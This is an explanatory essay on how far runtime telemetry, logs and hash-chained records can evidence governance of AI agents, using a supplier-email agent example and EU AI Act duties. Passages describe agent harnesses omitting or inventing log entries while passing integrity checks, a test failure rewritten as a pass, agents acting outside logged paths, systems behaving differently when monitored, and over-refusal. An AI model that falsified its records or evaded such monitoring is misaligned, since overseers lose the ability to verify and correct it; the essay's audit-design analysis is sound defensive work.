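# Telemetry as Evidence of AI Governance: What Runtime Signals Can and Cannot Show

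## What is AI telemetry, and what is it asked to prove?

AI telemetry is the data that a running AI system, or the infrastructure around it, automatically records about what the system does. Engineers have long collected such data from web servers and payment systems to find faults. Companies that run AI systems also show it to customers, auditors and regulators as proof that the systems deserve trust. A dashboard might show four hundred blocked actions, an approval on file for every email, and no incidents this quarter. Concluding from these figures that the system is under control takes several inferences, most of which depend on information the dashboard doesn't show.

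### One run of an agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent write to its suppliers. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act by calling tools, such as a database or a mail server. The company requires a person to approve every external email.

An employee asks the agent to tell a supplier about a new delivery date (the request). The agent's software passes this to the language model along with standing instructions, and the model returns a proposal to look up the order (a model call). The software queries the order database (a tool call). A second model call produces a draft, which the software holds until a colleague clicks a button (the approval). The mail server then sends the message (the effect), which is the only part of the run the supplier sees.

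A log is a list of time-stamped entries, one for each event: at 10:02 the agent queried the database, at 10:04 user 17 approved draft 5521. A trace links the entries that belong to one run. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, a branching diagram of "spans", each a unit of work with its own duration and details. With a trace, an investigator can follow the email back through the approval and the database query to the original request. A metric is a number calculated over many events, such as the median response time or the share of external emails that have an approval entry. An alert is a message software sends to a person when an event or a metric crosses a preset limit.

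These terms were already used for ordinary software, where logs hold mostly errors and metrics cover things like processor load. Naik and colleagues point out that for language models, logs can also record model outputs, attempted attacks and when safety filters are triggered, and metrics can include running costs and shifts in the kind of input the system receives.

A signal is a quantity that someone computes from telemetry and treats as a sign of something else. For example, the share of an agent's emails with an approval entry is a metric. It becomes a signal when someone treats it as evidence that people supervise the agent. That interpretation may be wrong even if the number is correct, because the colleague who approves the emails may click the button within a second of every draft appearing.

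### The system, its controls and the organisation

People offer telemetry in support of at least three different statements, and they often slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim is that the system works, which here means that the agent sends the right date to the right supplier. Telemetry is good at showing that the mail server accepted the message and how long everything took. To know whether the date was right, someone has to compare it with the ground truth, the actual delivery schedule, which the agent's own records may not contain.

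A second statement is that the controls work, which here means that the approval step stops bad emails. This is separate from the first statement because an agent that writes flawless emails never tests the approval step, and a careful approver can keep a poor agent from doing damage.

Governance performance is how well an organisation's rules, approvals, oversight and responses keep an AI system within its stated limits. It includes deciding which emails need approval and who may give it, and noticing and acting when user 17 approves everything. Little of this passes through the agent's software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures lie in delegation, unclear roles and the exercise of oversight. Remy Wehrung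 makes a related objection in the comments under *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post about an agent with permission to read, export and delete data, on a European Commission discussion forum. Wehrung thinks the prior question is why anyone granted those three permissions together, which cannot be explained by a record of what the agent then did with them. The reply in the same thread also makes a fair point, that without the record, outsiders have only the company's word that its design decisions turned out well.

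### Claims, evidence and assurance

A trust claim is a statement that others are asked to rely on, such as "a person approves every external email". Evidence for a claim is any record, test result or observation that one would expect more if the claim were true than if it were false. In symbols, E is evidence for the claim C when

P(E | C) / P(E | not C) > 1,

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing E if C is true. The further the ratio rises above one, the stronger the evidence.

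This definition is stricter than it looks, because the same figure can be evidence in one company and not in another, depending on how it was produced. Suppose the dashboard shows approval entries for 100% of external emails. If only a human click can create an entry, that figure would be surprising in a company where emails regularly went out unapproved, so it is good evidence that people are approving them. If the software instead records "approved" whenever nobody responds within a minute, the dashboard would show 100% whether or not anyone was looking, so the ratio is one and the figure supports nothing.

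Assurance is justified confidence that a trust claim is true, together with the argument and evidence behind it. Telemetry can supply part of the evidence, but somebody still has to make the argument. *Article 14 at runtime* explains that a monitoring tool produces evidence that a company can assemble into a case for its compliance with the law, but the tool does not assess that case. The company that uses the AI system remains responsible for the assessment, along with an officially designated outside assessor where the law involves one.

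Commercial tools can blur the line between evidence and verdict. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work at the firm Algen.AI, present a platform that turns telemetry into compliance packages matched to individual articles of the European Union's AI Act. The platform attaches a cryptographic hash to the records, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The hash helps show integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but it doesn't show whether user 17 read the email. Their paper distinguishes observability, which describes what happened, from governance, which prescribes what may happen. But it also calls the resulting registers "immutable ground truth", which goes too far because a sealed trace only preserves what the software wrote down.

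### What practitioners monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest recent survey of this field. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) started with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and a larger one with 157 attendees. Meanwhile, they expanded the reading list to 87 papers. Reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers by theme into six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question.

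| Category | Question | One difficulty that practitioners or papers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correct answers to compare outputs with arrive late or never |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Logs sit in many separate places |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Teams make too little use of telemetry on usage patterns |
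| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A system may behave differently when someone monitors it |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Few organisations track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm can spread thinly over thousands of people |

"Monitoring" here is broader than telemetry. It covers any measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial use, including field studies and user surveys.

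The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage. Attendees reported that they often did not know what to monitor or how, had no standards for judging their monitoring, and had unclear plans for handling anomalies. One complained that practitioners ignore the uncertainty in their own monitoring results. Another asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. Rao and colleagues list the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions, so anyone who already gives dashboards to auditors is relying on a relationship that has not been worked out.

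This is a collection of expert opinion and should be weighed as such. The organisers worked from notes, without recordings, and the literature search ended in June 2025. The collection is good evidence that specialists lack agreed methods, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails.

Rao and colleagues deliberately limited their categories to the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, so the categories leave out how the organization governs the system. A company could have good answers to all six questions this month and still have nobody responsible for answering them next month. Compliance comes closest to governance performance, but it covers only whether the system adheres to the rules. It was also one of the two categories that came up least in both the workshops and the papers.

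### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping for "high-risk" systems. These are systems with certain uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and certain systems in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Four of the Act's duties are relevant here.

The first concerns logging. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system presents a risk, spot substantial modifications, and monitor the system in operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

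The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires both the provider (who develops the system or markets it under its own name) and the deployer (who uses it) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period (Articles 19 and 26(6)).

The third duty is post-market monitoring. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Each provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the European Union has given the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for it.

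Finally, providers must report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at the latest. The report normally goes to the national authority where the incident occurred, but for some systems, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, it goes to the Commission's AI Office.

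Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk requirements, including those on logging and log retention, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing the articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports, so on the wording alone those two articles have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is hard to see whom the two articles could bind before then. Systems already on the market when the requirements start will fall under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

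For now, the AI Act largely leaves companies that offer telemetry as proof free to choose what to record and how long to keep it. Even after 2027, a system can meet the logging duty by being able to record the relevant events, whether or not those records support a particular trust claim.

### From a record to a trust claim

For the claim that a person approves every external email, the inference has five steps.

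1. The telemetry captured the event. This fails if the agent can reach a second mail server that keeps no log. Such a gap is a failure of completeness, and the entries that do exist may all be accurate.
2. The signal measures the property. An approval entry shows that someone clicked. If "approves" means that a person read the email and could have refused it, the click is a proxy, an easily measured quantity standing in for a harder one.
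3. The sample supports the rate. Forty emails without a lapse are compatible with a lapse rate of several per cent, and "every" is a strong word.
4. The conditions still hold. Records from the spring describe the model, tools and staff of the spring. If the company has since replaced the model, they may say little about today's agent.
5. Nobody has gamed the measurement. If a manager's bonus depends on the approval share, staff will find ways to produce approvals. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target.

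Any of the five steps can fail while the other four hold, so each needs its own check. For instance, the fingerprints that protect a log from alteration don't verify the third step. Being fairly sure of each step is also not enough to be fairly sure of the claim. If each step had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because real failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, a bonus that tempts staff to click without reading may also tempt them to switch off the log. A failed step also leaves open whether the claim is true. The colleague may have read every email carefully even if the company can't show it.

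## Which claims can a log settle?

A log can prove that an event happened, and it can refute a claim that something always happens, but it can't prove such a claim by itself. If a company claims that its agent emailed a supplier on 3 March, one authentic entry from the mail server proves it. If the company claims that a person approves every external email, one unapproved email refutes it. A thousand approved emails don't prove it, because the claim also covers any emails missing from the log. The company would also have to show that the log contains every email. The log alone can't show this, because an email that the software failed to record leaves no entry, just like an email that nobody sent.

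Telemetry is therefore much better at finding things than at ruling them out.

### What telemetry can find

Companies often build their register of AI systems by asking teams to declare what they run. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that queries a company's cloud services instead. On 6 April 2026, the platform ran read-only checks on eight services at a financial company. One check went through the models available in one region of Amazon Bedrock, found four in active use, and compared them with the register. The register did not list acme-custom-classifier-v1, a model the company had fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes) and put into production. The model had no accountable owner, risk classification or training record.

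Here telemetry found a model that self-reporting had missed. The claim that the company runs an undeclared model is an existence claim, so one finding settles it. The same finding refutes the universal claim that the register lists every AI system. Another check in the same run searched 2,847 traces and found 43 email addresses and 112 patterns resembling full names, which the company's software had failed to remove from its logs.

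The study is still thin evidence for the platform. It covers one run on one workspace, which Bandara and colleagues call "representative" but which is named "Acme", a common placeholder. The scan found the model in a cloud inventory, so this result doesn't test the paper's main discovery method, which reads traces. Nobody counted the undeclared systems that the scan missed, and it would not have detected a model that a team ran with a provider outside the eight services. Gunaratna's contact address also suggests a commercial interest in Compliance OS, the product that the run tested. Finding one unknown system doesn't establish the paper's claim that the approach "eliminates the category of unknown AI systems".

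### Writing a claim that records can settle

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapt a rule from professional auditing. Before accepting certain engagements, an auditor has to ask whether there are suitable criteria to judge by and whether the evidence is obtainable. In the same way, a claim about an agent is auditable when someone specifies four things before reaching any verdict:

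1. the policy, including its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who or what writes each one;
4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test regardless of what the log contains. Naming the writer of a record matters because how far an auditor can trust it depends on who created it and who could have changed it.

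Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one authentic action broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action conforms and there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Contradicting a claim can require a complete record, because the violation is often an absence. One unapproved email refutes the claim that every email was approved, but the auditor can only know that nobody approved it if the approval log has no gaps at the relevant time.

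Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six claims that companies commonly make.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run records match the model, tools and controls in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | The agent's log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
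| "A person approves every external transmission." | A separate authorisation server holds a person's approval for each transmission and its details, valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, applied to the action and approval records | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
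| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | The log matches a checkpoint that another party holds, and also matches a record that the agent does not write | Whether the log really is tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | A named version, a comparison with a trivial baseline for each data source, and a repeatable run | Whether the result transfers to a new deployment or data source |

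The last claim concerns spotting agents that have more permissions than their task needs. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations. A set of detection rules scored 0.654 out of 1 on a measure that both misses and false alarms lower, only slightly better than the 0.601 scored by flagging every configuration. On two of the six data sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything.

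### One claim, five states of the evidence

The paper's main example is a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues rewrite this as the claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an external address in March 2026, the email met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant, a permission issued by an authorisation server, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. Three systems keep the relevant records: the agent, the authorisation server, and the mail gateway that every external email has to pass through.

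An auditor who has only the configuration can see that the agent is allowed to email any address and that the firm has set up an approval step. The auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true, because settings don't record emails.

Next, the auditor gets all three logs for one email. The authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, and the recipient and the attachment's hash are the same in all three logs. This email met the policy. To confirm the claim about March, the auditor still needs to find the same match for each of the other deliveries.

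Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, but the authorisation server's log has no grant for the email. If the server's log is complete for the period, this one email contradicts the March claim, but it shows only that the firm did not follow P-7. The employee may well have clicked the button and meant to approve the email.

For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. This email is undecidable. The missing records don't show that a violation occurred, but the auditor should report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping. The firm might also restrict the agent until the gap is fixed to reduce risk, but that would not establish what happened in March.

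Finally, the auditor receives a signed agent log that passes every integrity check. It lists three emails with attachments, while the email gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Even with the gateway's independent record, the auditor can't settle the case without evidence of which program sent the email.

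Zhao and colleagues constructed these records as teaching examples and did not run an agent. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts. The researchers propose testing this by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some fields or entire logs, and counting the wrong verdicts.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support "every"

The example leads to three conditions: an independent record must cover every action, the approval must be tied to the details of the action, and someone must check completeness separately from integrity. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, no claim of this kind can be judged "supported" unless all three hold.

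All three proofs use the same idea. Suppose an agent's log for March lists two emails, both of which were approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third that nobody approved and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so anyone who judges from it alone has to give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that isn't wrong in either case.

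The coverage condition follows because the independent records can't support the claim if an unapproved email could be added to any history without changing them. A gateway that every email must pass through removes this problem, because its log would include the third email.

For authorisation, the second history contains the same emails but no real approval. If only the agent records approvals, its records can look the same in both histories. An independent approval log can also look the same if it leaves out the recipient, since the person may have approved sending the document to somebody else. A person doesn't have to confirm every email separately. Zhao and colleagues accept one approval for a defined batch, partly because constant confirmations may encourage people to click without thinking.

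Suppose the agent protects its log's integrity by signing the log and giving its hash to an outside party. The signed entries and the hash are the same whether the agent never sent the third email or sent it and left it out of the log, so every check passes in both cases.

The proofs use a simplified model, which assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. The model also assumes that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them, that the audited party can't alter their logs, and that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. In practice, agent software can also invent entries, as an experiment described below shows. The impossibility results still hold if the model allows invented entries, because this only adds more histories that fit the same records. However, it weakens contradictions that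 rely on the agent's own record of what it sent.

The standard of proof is also strict, since a rule fails if it could be wrong in even one possible history. Auditors usually accept some risk of error, whereas Zhao and colleagues set aside sampling and materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters). A log that can't prove every email was approved may still be evidence that it was. Suppose the logging software loses 10% of entries at random. If exactly one email was unapproved, there would be a 10% chance that the log showed no violations. If every email was approved, the log would certainly show none. A log without violations therefore favours "no violations" over "one violation" by ten to one.

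That calculation does not hold when the same cause produces both the violation and the missing log entry. If emails skip approval because they leave through a route that also skips the log, a clean log is equally likely whether or not violations occurred, so it is not evidence that emails were approved. An operator who chooses which entries to keep creates the same problem deliberately. An auditor who has only the agent's log should therefore ask why entries go missing as well as how many do.

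### Hashes, signatures and checkpoints

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. It links auditability to logging, tamper-evidence and reconstruction after incidents. Tamper-evidence is the best developed of these and uses a few simple tools.

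In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If e₅₀ is the text of entry 50 and H is the hash function, then

h₅₀ = H(e₅₀, h₄₉).

If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But someone who controls the whole log can edit entry 50 and recalculate every later hash, and the chain will pass the check. The forum post *Article 14 at runtime* therefore overstates what hash chains can do when it recommends them for tamper-evidence "without a trusted third party". To expose a rewritten chain, somebody else must hold an earlier hash, called a checkpoint or anchor. A signature doesn't remove this need, because the owner of the key can also sign the rewritten version.

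*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what each mechanism supports and the assumptions it depends on. The paper is a conceptual proposal and does not evaluate a working system, but its distinctions are useful.

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored record matches an earlier hash | The record still exists in the same format | Whether the record is true or complete |
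| Outside checkpoint | The hash existed by a certain time | Outsiders can check the anchoring system | Exactly when the event happened |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The owner kept the key safe | Whether the signer was honest |
| Recorded approval | Someone recorded a decision to approve | Separate checks confirm the person's identity and authority | Whether the person understood the consequences |
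| Capture by a logger | The event passed through the logging path | Nothing can silently bypass the logger | Whether other events took another path |

What a hash can show also depends on which data it covers. In AI Trust OS, the platform that found the undeclared model, the software gives each finding a "watermark", which is a hash of the finding's identifier, its status and the customer's workspace. Someone could therefore change the finding's description and the watermark would still match. As described in the paper, the calculation also uses no secret key, so someone who changed a "fail" to a "pass" could compute a new watermark.

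*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental format for evidence about individual decisions by an AI system, turns these differences into levels. A Core record has a valid structure and consistent hashes, but an attacker can produce both by inventing a whole new chain. An Authenticated record is also signed with a key that the verifier accepts. For a Witnessed record, an independent party has also signed the latest point in the chain, so the producer can't cut off recent entries or present an old copy without detection. This protects the chain only up to the point the witness signed, and a dishonest witness could sign conflicting versions for different people.

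None of these levels establishes that a record is true, because, as Abak acknowledges, the holder of a valid key can sign a false report. AIREP also uses separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows, its execution, and the observed effect. For the agent that writes to suppliers, these would be the approval, the instruction to the mail server, the sending, and the email's arrival. Evidence of one doesn't count as evidence of the next, and if a record is missing, the relevant check is reported as missing or not evaluated, never as passed. There is little independent experience with the format so far. By mid-September 2026, no outside developers had shown that one program could write these records and another could verify them using the same version of the format.

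### What a second record adds

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a log can pass an integrity check and still be false. The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and then made it falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs, but a ledger kept by a separate process outside the harness exposed the falsification every time.

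Logs can mislead even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model's reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with unmodified software, 19 logs were missing replies for this or a similar reason. Those logs contained nothing false and did not look incomplete. Overall, only 33 of the 365 unaltered records compared with the outside ledger were misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

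Reading a log carefully doesn't reliably show whether it has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies and 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered copies.

Comparing the log with the outside ledger worked much better. Events that appear only in the ledger were omitted from the log, and events that appear only in the log were invented or altered. In the best-controlled test, where all rules were fixed before the runs began, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test, it flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exceptions, some of them after reading those records.

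A second record also has blind spots. In a further experiment, a program changed a failed software test's result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The ledger's copy of the messages to the model therefore contained the same false result, but another part of the ledger exposed the change because it had recorded the failure code directly from the test. Anyone relying on the ledger also has to trust whoever runs it, although the researchers could check theirs against the model provider's copies of 708 calls, which all matched. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

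Agent frameworks rarely keep records that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. Dai and colleagues had a language model read the source code of sixteen frameworks, and a model from another vendor checked its judgements. Neither model found a framework that keeps such a record.

### Can a log be complete by design?

Designers disagree about whether to promise a complete record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log with outside checkpoints and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The log protects events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that all of them do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls its evidence records "complete by construction" because its audit layer is built to record every decision without relying on developers to remember logging.

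At most, that promise covers decisions that pass through the architecture, not an agent that finds a second mail server. To extend it to every external action, someone has to show there is no other way out. Dai and colleagues did this for their 84 cleanest runs by confining each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging system and confirming that no other outside connection succeeded. A company that wants to call its log complete could offer the same kind of evidence.

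Numbering a log's entries can show that some are missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing recorders outside the agents' control at five points, including every model call and every tool use. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 51 follows entry 49, the gap is visible. An email that never passes a recorder gets no number and leaves no gap, so the paper limits its guarantee to the channels that the recorders monitor. It reports no test results for the design.

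Where no gateway sees everything, a company can at least compare its log with the events it should contain. Brömme defines the coverage of mandatory events as

C = M / N,

where N is the number of events that an independent source leads one to expect and M is how many of them have a confirmed record. Suppose the order database shows 40 changed delivery dates, each of which requires an email to the supplier, and the log contains 38 of those emails. Coverage is 38/40, or 95%. If the company instead counts the expected emails from the log itself, it gets 38/38 and reports 100%. Even an honest 100% leaves out emails that nobody expected, such as one to a journalist.

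### When fields or whole logs are missing

Collecting more entries doesn't help if they all lack the same necessary detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that a machine can check. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, ten million approval entries without a recipient won't show whether anyone approved sending a document to a particular address.

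Investigators can sometimes recover part of what a lost log contained. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, leaving a statistical mark of which agent wrote the text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of the text to the right agent without using logs. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5 to 24.5%, against at most 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17 to 25% of the time, so unless the measure is stricter than plain accuracy, little information about who wrote the text survived.

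The method also has to be in place before the log disappears, and it recovers only who wrote what. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't repair altered records or check whether an agent followed a policy. Keeping proper records from the start seems to add little overhead by comparison. They cite a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

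### Are auditable claims too narrow?

The auditable version of the firm's promise leaves out emails without attachments and accepts approvals for whole batches. It also doesn't require the approver to have read anything, although most people who hear the promise would assume they had. One could reasonably object that the method replaces the promise people care about with one that is easier to check. A firm could collect supported claims all year and still run an agent its customers would not trust if they knew more about it.

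I think the objection is correct about what a supported claim is worth, but it doesn't justify the broader promise. If a firm says its agent is "trustworthy" without specifying further, no log entry could contradict it, so customers learn very little. The claim about March could turn out to be false, which would count against the firm's trustworthiness on most understandings of the word. Zhao and colleagues' worksheet also shows the original promise next to the version the auditor checked, so a customer who cares about emails without attachments can see that nobody examined them.

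People can check some of the claims that the method places out of reach, even where automatic checks can't. For example, no log field shows whether an email "discloses no identifying information", but a reviewer can read the email and judge if the log keeps its text. It is harder to establish what the approver understood, because neither a click nor a formal grant records it. That would require some test of the approvers themselves.

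Records can settle each claim a firm makes, but someone still has to argue that these are the claims that matter. A firm can support ten claims about its approval records and never address why the agent needed access to confidential documents.

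## Do the chosen signals measure how well a system is governed?

Suppose the log of the agent that writes to suppliers is complete and unaltered, and shows that human reviewers rejected or rewrote 2% of the agent's drafts last month. The company presents this override rate as a sign of good oversight, reasoning that the agent seldom errs and people step in when it does. But the rate would also be 2% if 40% of the drafts contained an error and the reviewers caught one error in twenty.

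### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this problem because they can't directly observe properties such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such a property a construct, and they call the degree to which a test captures it construct validity. In a 1955 passage quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a test needs "construct validation" whenever people read it as a measure of something they can't define by a measuring procedure.

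Good oversight is also a construct, and turning it into a number takes several choices. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a scheme by Hanna Wallach and colleagues that separates these choices. In the email example, the company starts with the broad idea of "good oversight" and narrows it to a definition, "reviewers catch harmful errors before an email goes out." It then picks an instrument, the share of drafts with an override entry, and gets a measurement of 2%. Hash chains and outside ledgers protect the measurement, but they can't correct a poor choice of instrument.

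The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a measure can fail. It may leave out part of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), or it may change for unrelated reasons (construct-irrelevant variance). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of both in studies of AI tools. A study may cover only the part of the work that the model makes easier, or scores may rise because AI-assisted answers are longer and more fluent. The override rate has both faults, because it leaves out every error that the reviewers missed and goes up if a new manager dislikes the agent's tone.

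*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas into computing. It treats the link between a construct and the observable data as a statistical model whose assumptions people can examine. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) adds that every proxy is such a model, even if nobody wrote the assumptions down. Its example is an employer who uses past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality, which would make anyone with an unfairly low salary look like a worse worker. A company that uses its override rate as a proxy for oversight likewise assumes that reviewers notice errors.

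Researchers have several tests for such assumptions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describe them for AI evaluation, and they work for an override rate as well:

- Content validity asks whether the measure covers every important part of the construct. The override rate covers the review of drafts but not the decision about which emails need a review.
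- Convergent validity asks whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, such as a second team's verdict on a sample of approved emails.
- Discriminant validity asks whether the measure stays unrelated to other things. If overrides fall every Friday afternoon, the rate partly measures how tired the reviewers are.
- Predictive validity asks whether the measure forecasts something that matters, such as complaints from suppliers.
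- Hypothesis validity asks whether the measure moves as known facts say it should. If the company switches to a worse model, overrides should rise.

The convergent test is hard to set up for the override rate because it isn't clear whether good oversight should go with a high rate or a low one. Until a company can say in advance which rates would indicate poor oversight, it can't use the override rate to measure oversight.

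*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation. A large recent exception is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers report a model's capability and safety. The study dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores barely differed or formatting problems distorted the rankings. It then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models, since two benchmarks of the same property should produce similar rankings.

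Many pairs of safety benchmarks, covering bias, refusal of harmful requests, and recognition of unsafe content, produced model rankings with correlations near or below zero. Rankings on one bias benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Developers often report this benchmark as their only evidence on bias when they release a commercial model.

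Desai and colleagues note that "bias" may cover several separate properties, in which case two valid tests could disagree, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. They also didn't adjust for general ability, which raises a model's scores on many tests at once. Still, customers have little support for treating a single bias score as a measure of bias in general.

### The same reading in opposite situations

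Desai and colleagues found that models that scored well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A high refusal count can therefore mean that a model is careful or that it is obstructive. The number of agent actions blocked by a filter, a popular measure of governance, is ambiguous in the same way. Other common signals are no better on their own.

| Reading | A well-governed system | A badly governed system | What would tell them apart |
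|---|---|---|---|
| 400 blocked actions | The filter stopped 400 harmful actions | The filter stops harmless work and lets harmful actions through | People check samples of blocked and allowed actions |
| 2% of drafts overridden | The agent rarely errs | Reviewers approve almost everything | The company plants known errors among the drafts |
| Median approval time of five seconds | The emails are short and routine | Reviewers click without reading | Approval times for long or unusual drafts |
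| Three policy violations | Staff and agents keep to the rules | The software checks only three of the twenty rules | A list showing which rules have a working check |
| No incidents | Nothing went wrong | Nobody knows where to report a problem | Complaints, refunds and suppliers' own records |

A change in a reading is hard to interpret too. Recorded violations may triple because a company has bought a better detector. Approval times may double because reviewers have started to read the drafts, or because the drafts are waiting for a reviewer who is on holiday. These changes can occur even when nobody has a motive to distort the figures.

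The ambiguity of the override rate has a simple algebraic form. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error and r the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers never override a good draft, then

override rate = q × r.

The log supplies only the left side of the equation, which isn't enough to solve for the two unknowns on the right. More months of the same log would make the left side more precise, but the unknowns still couldn't be separated.

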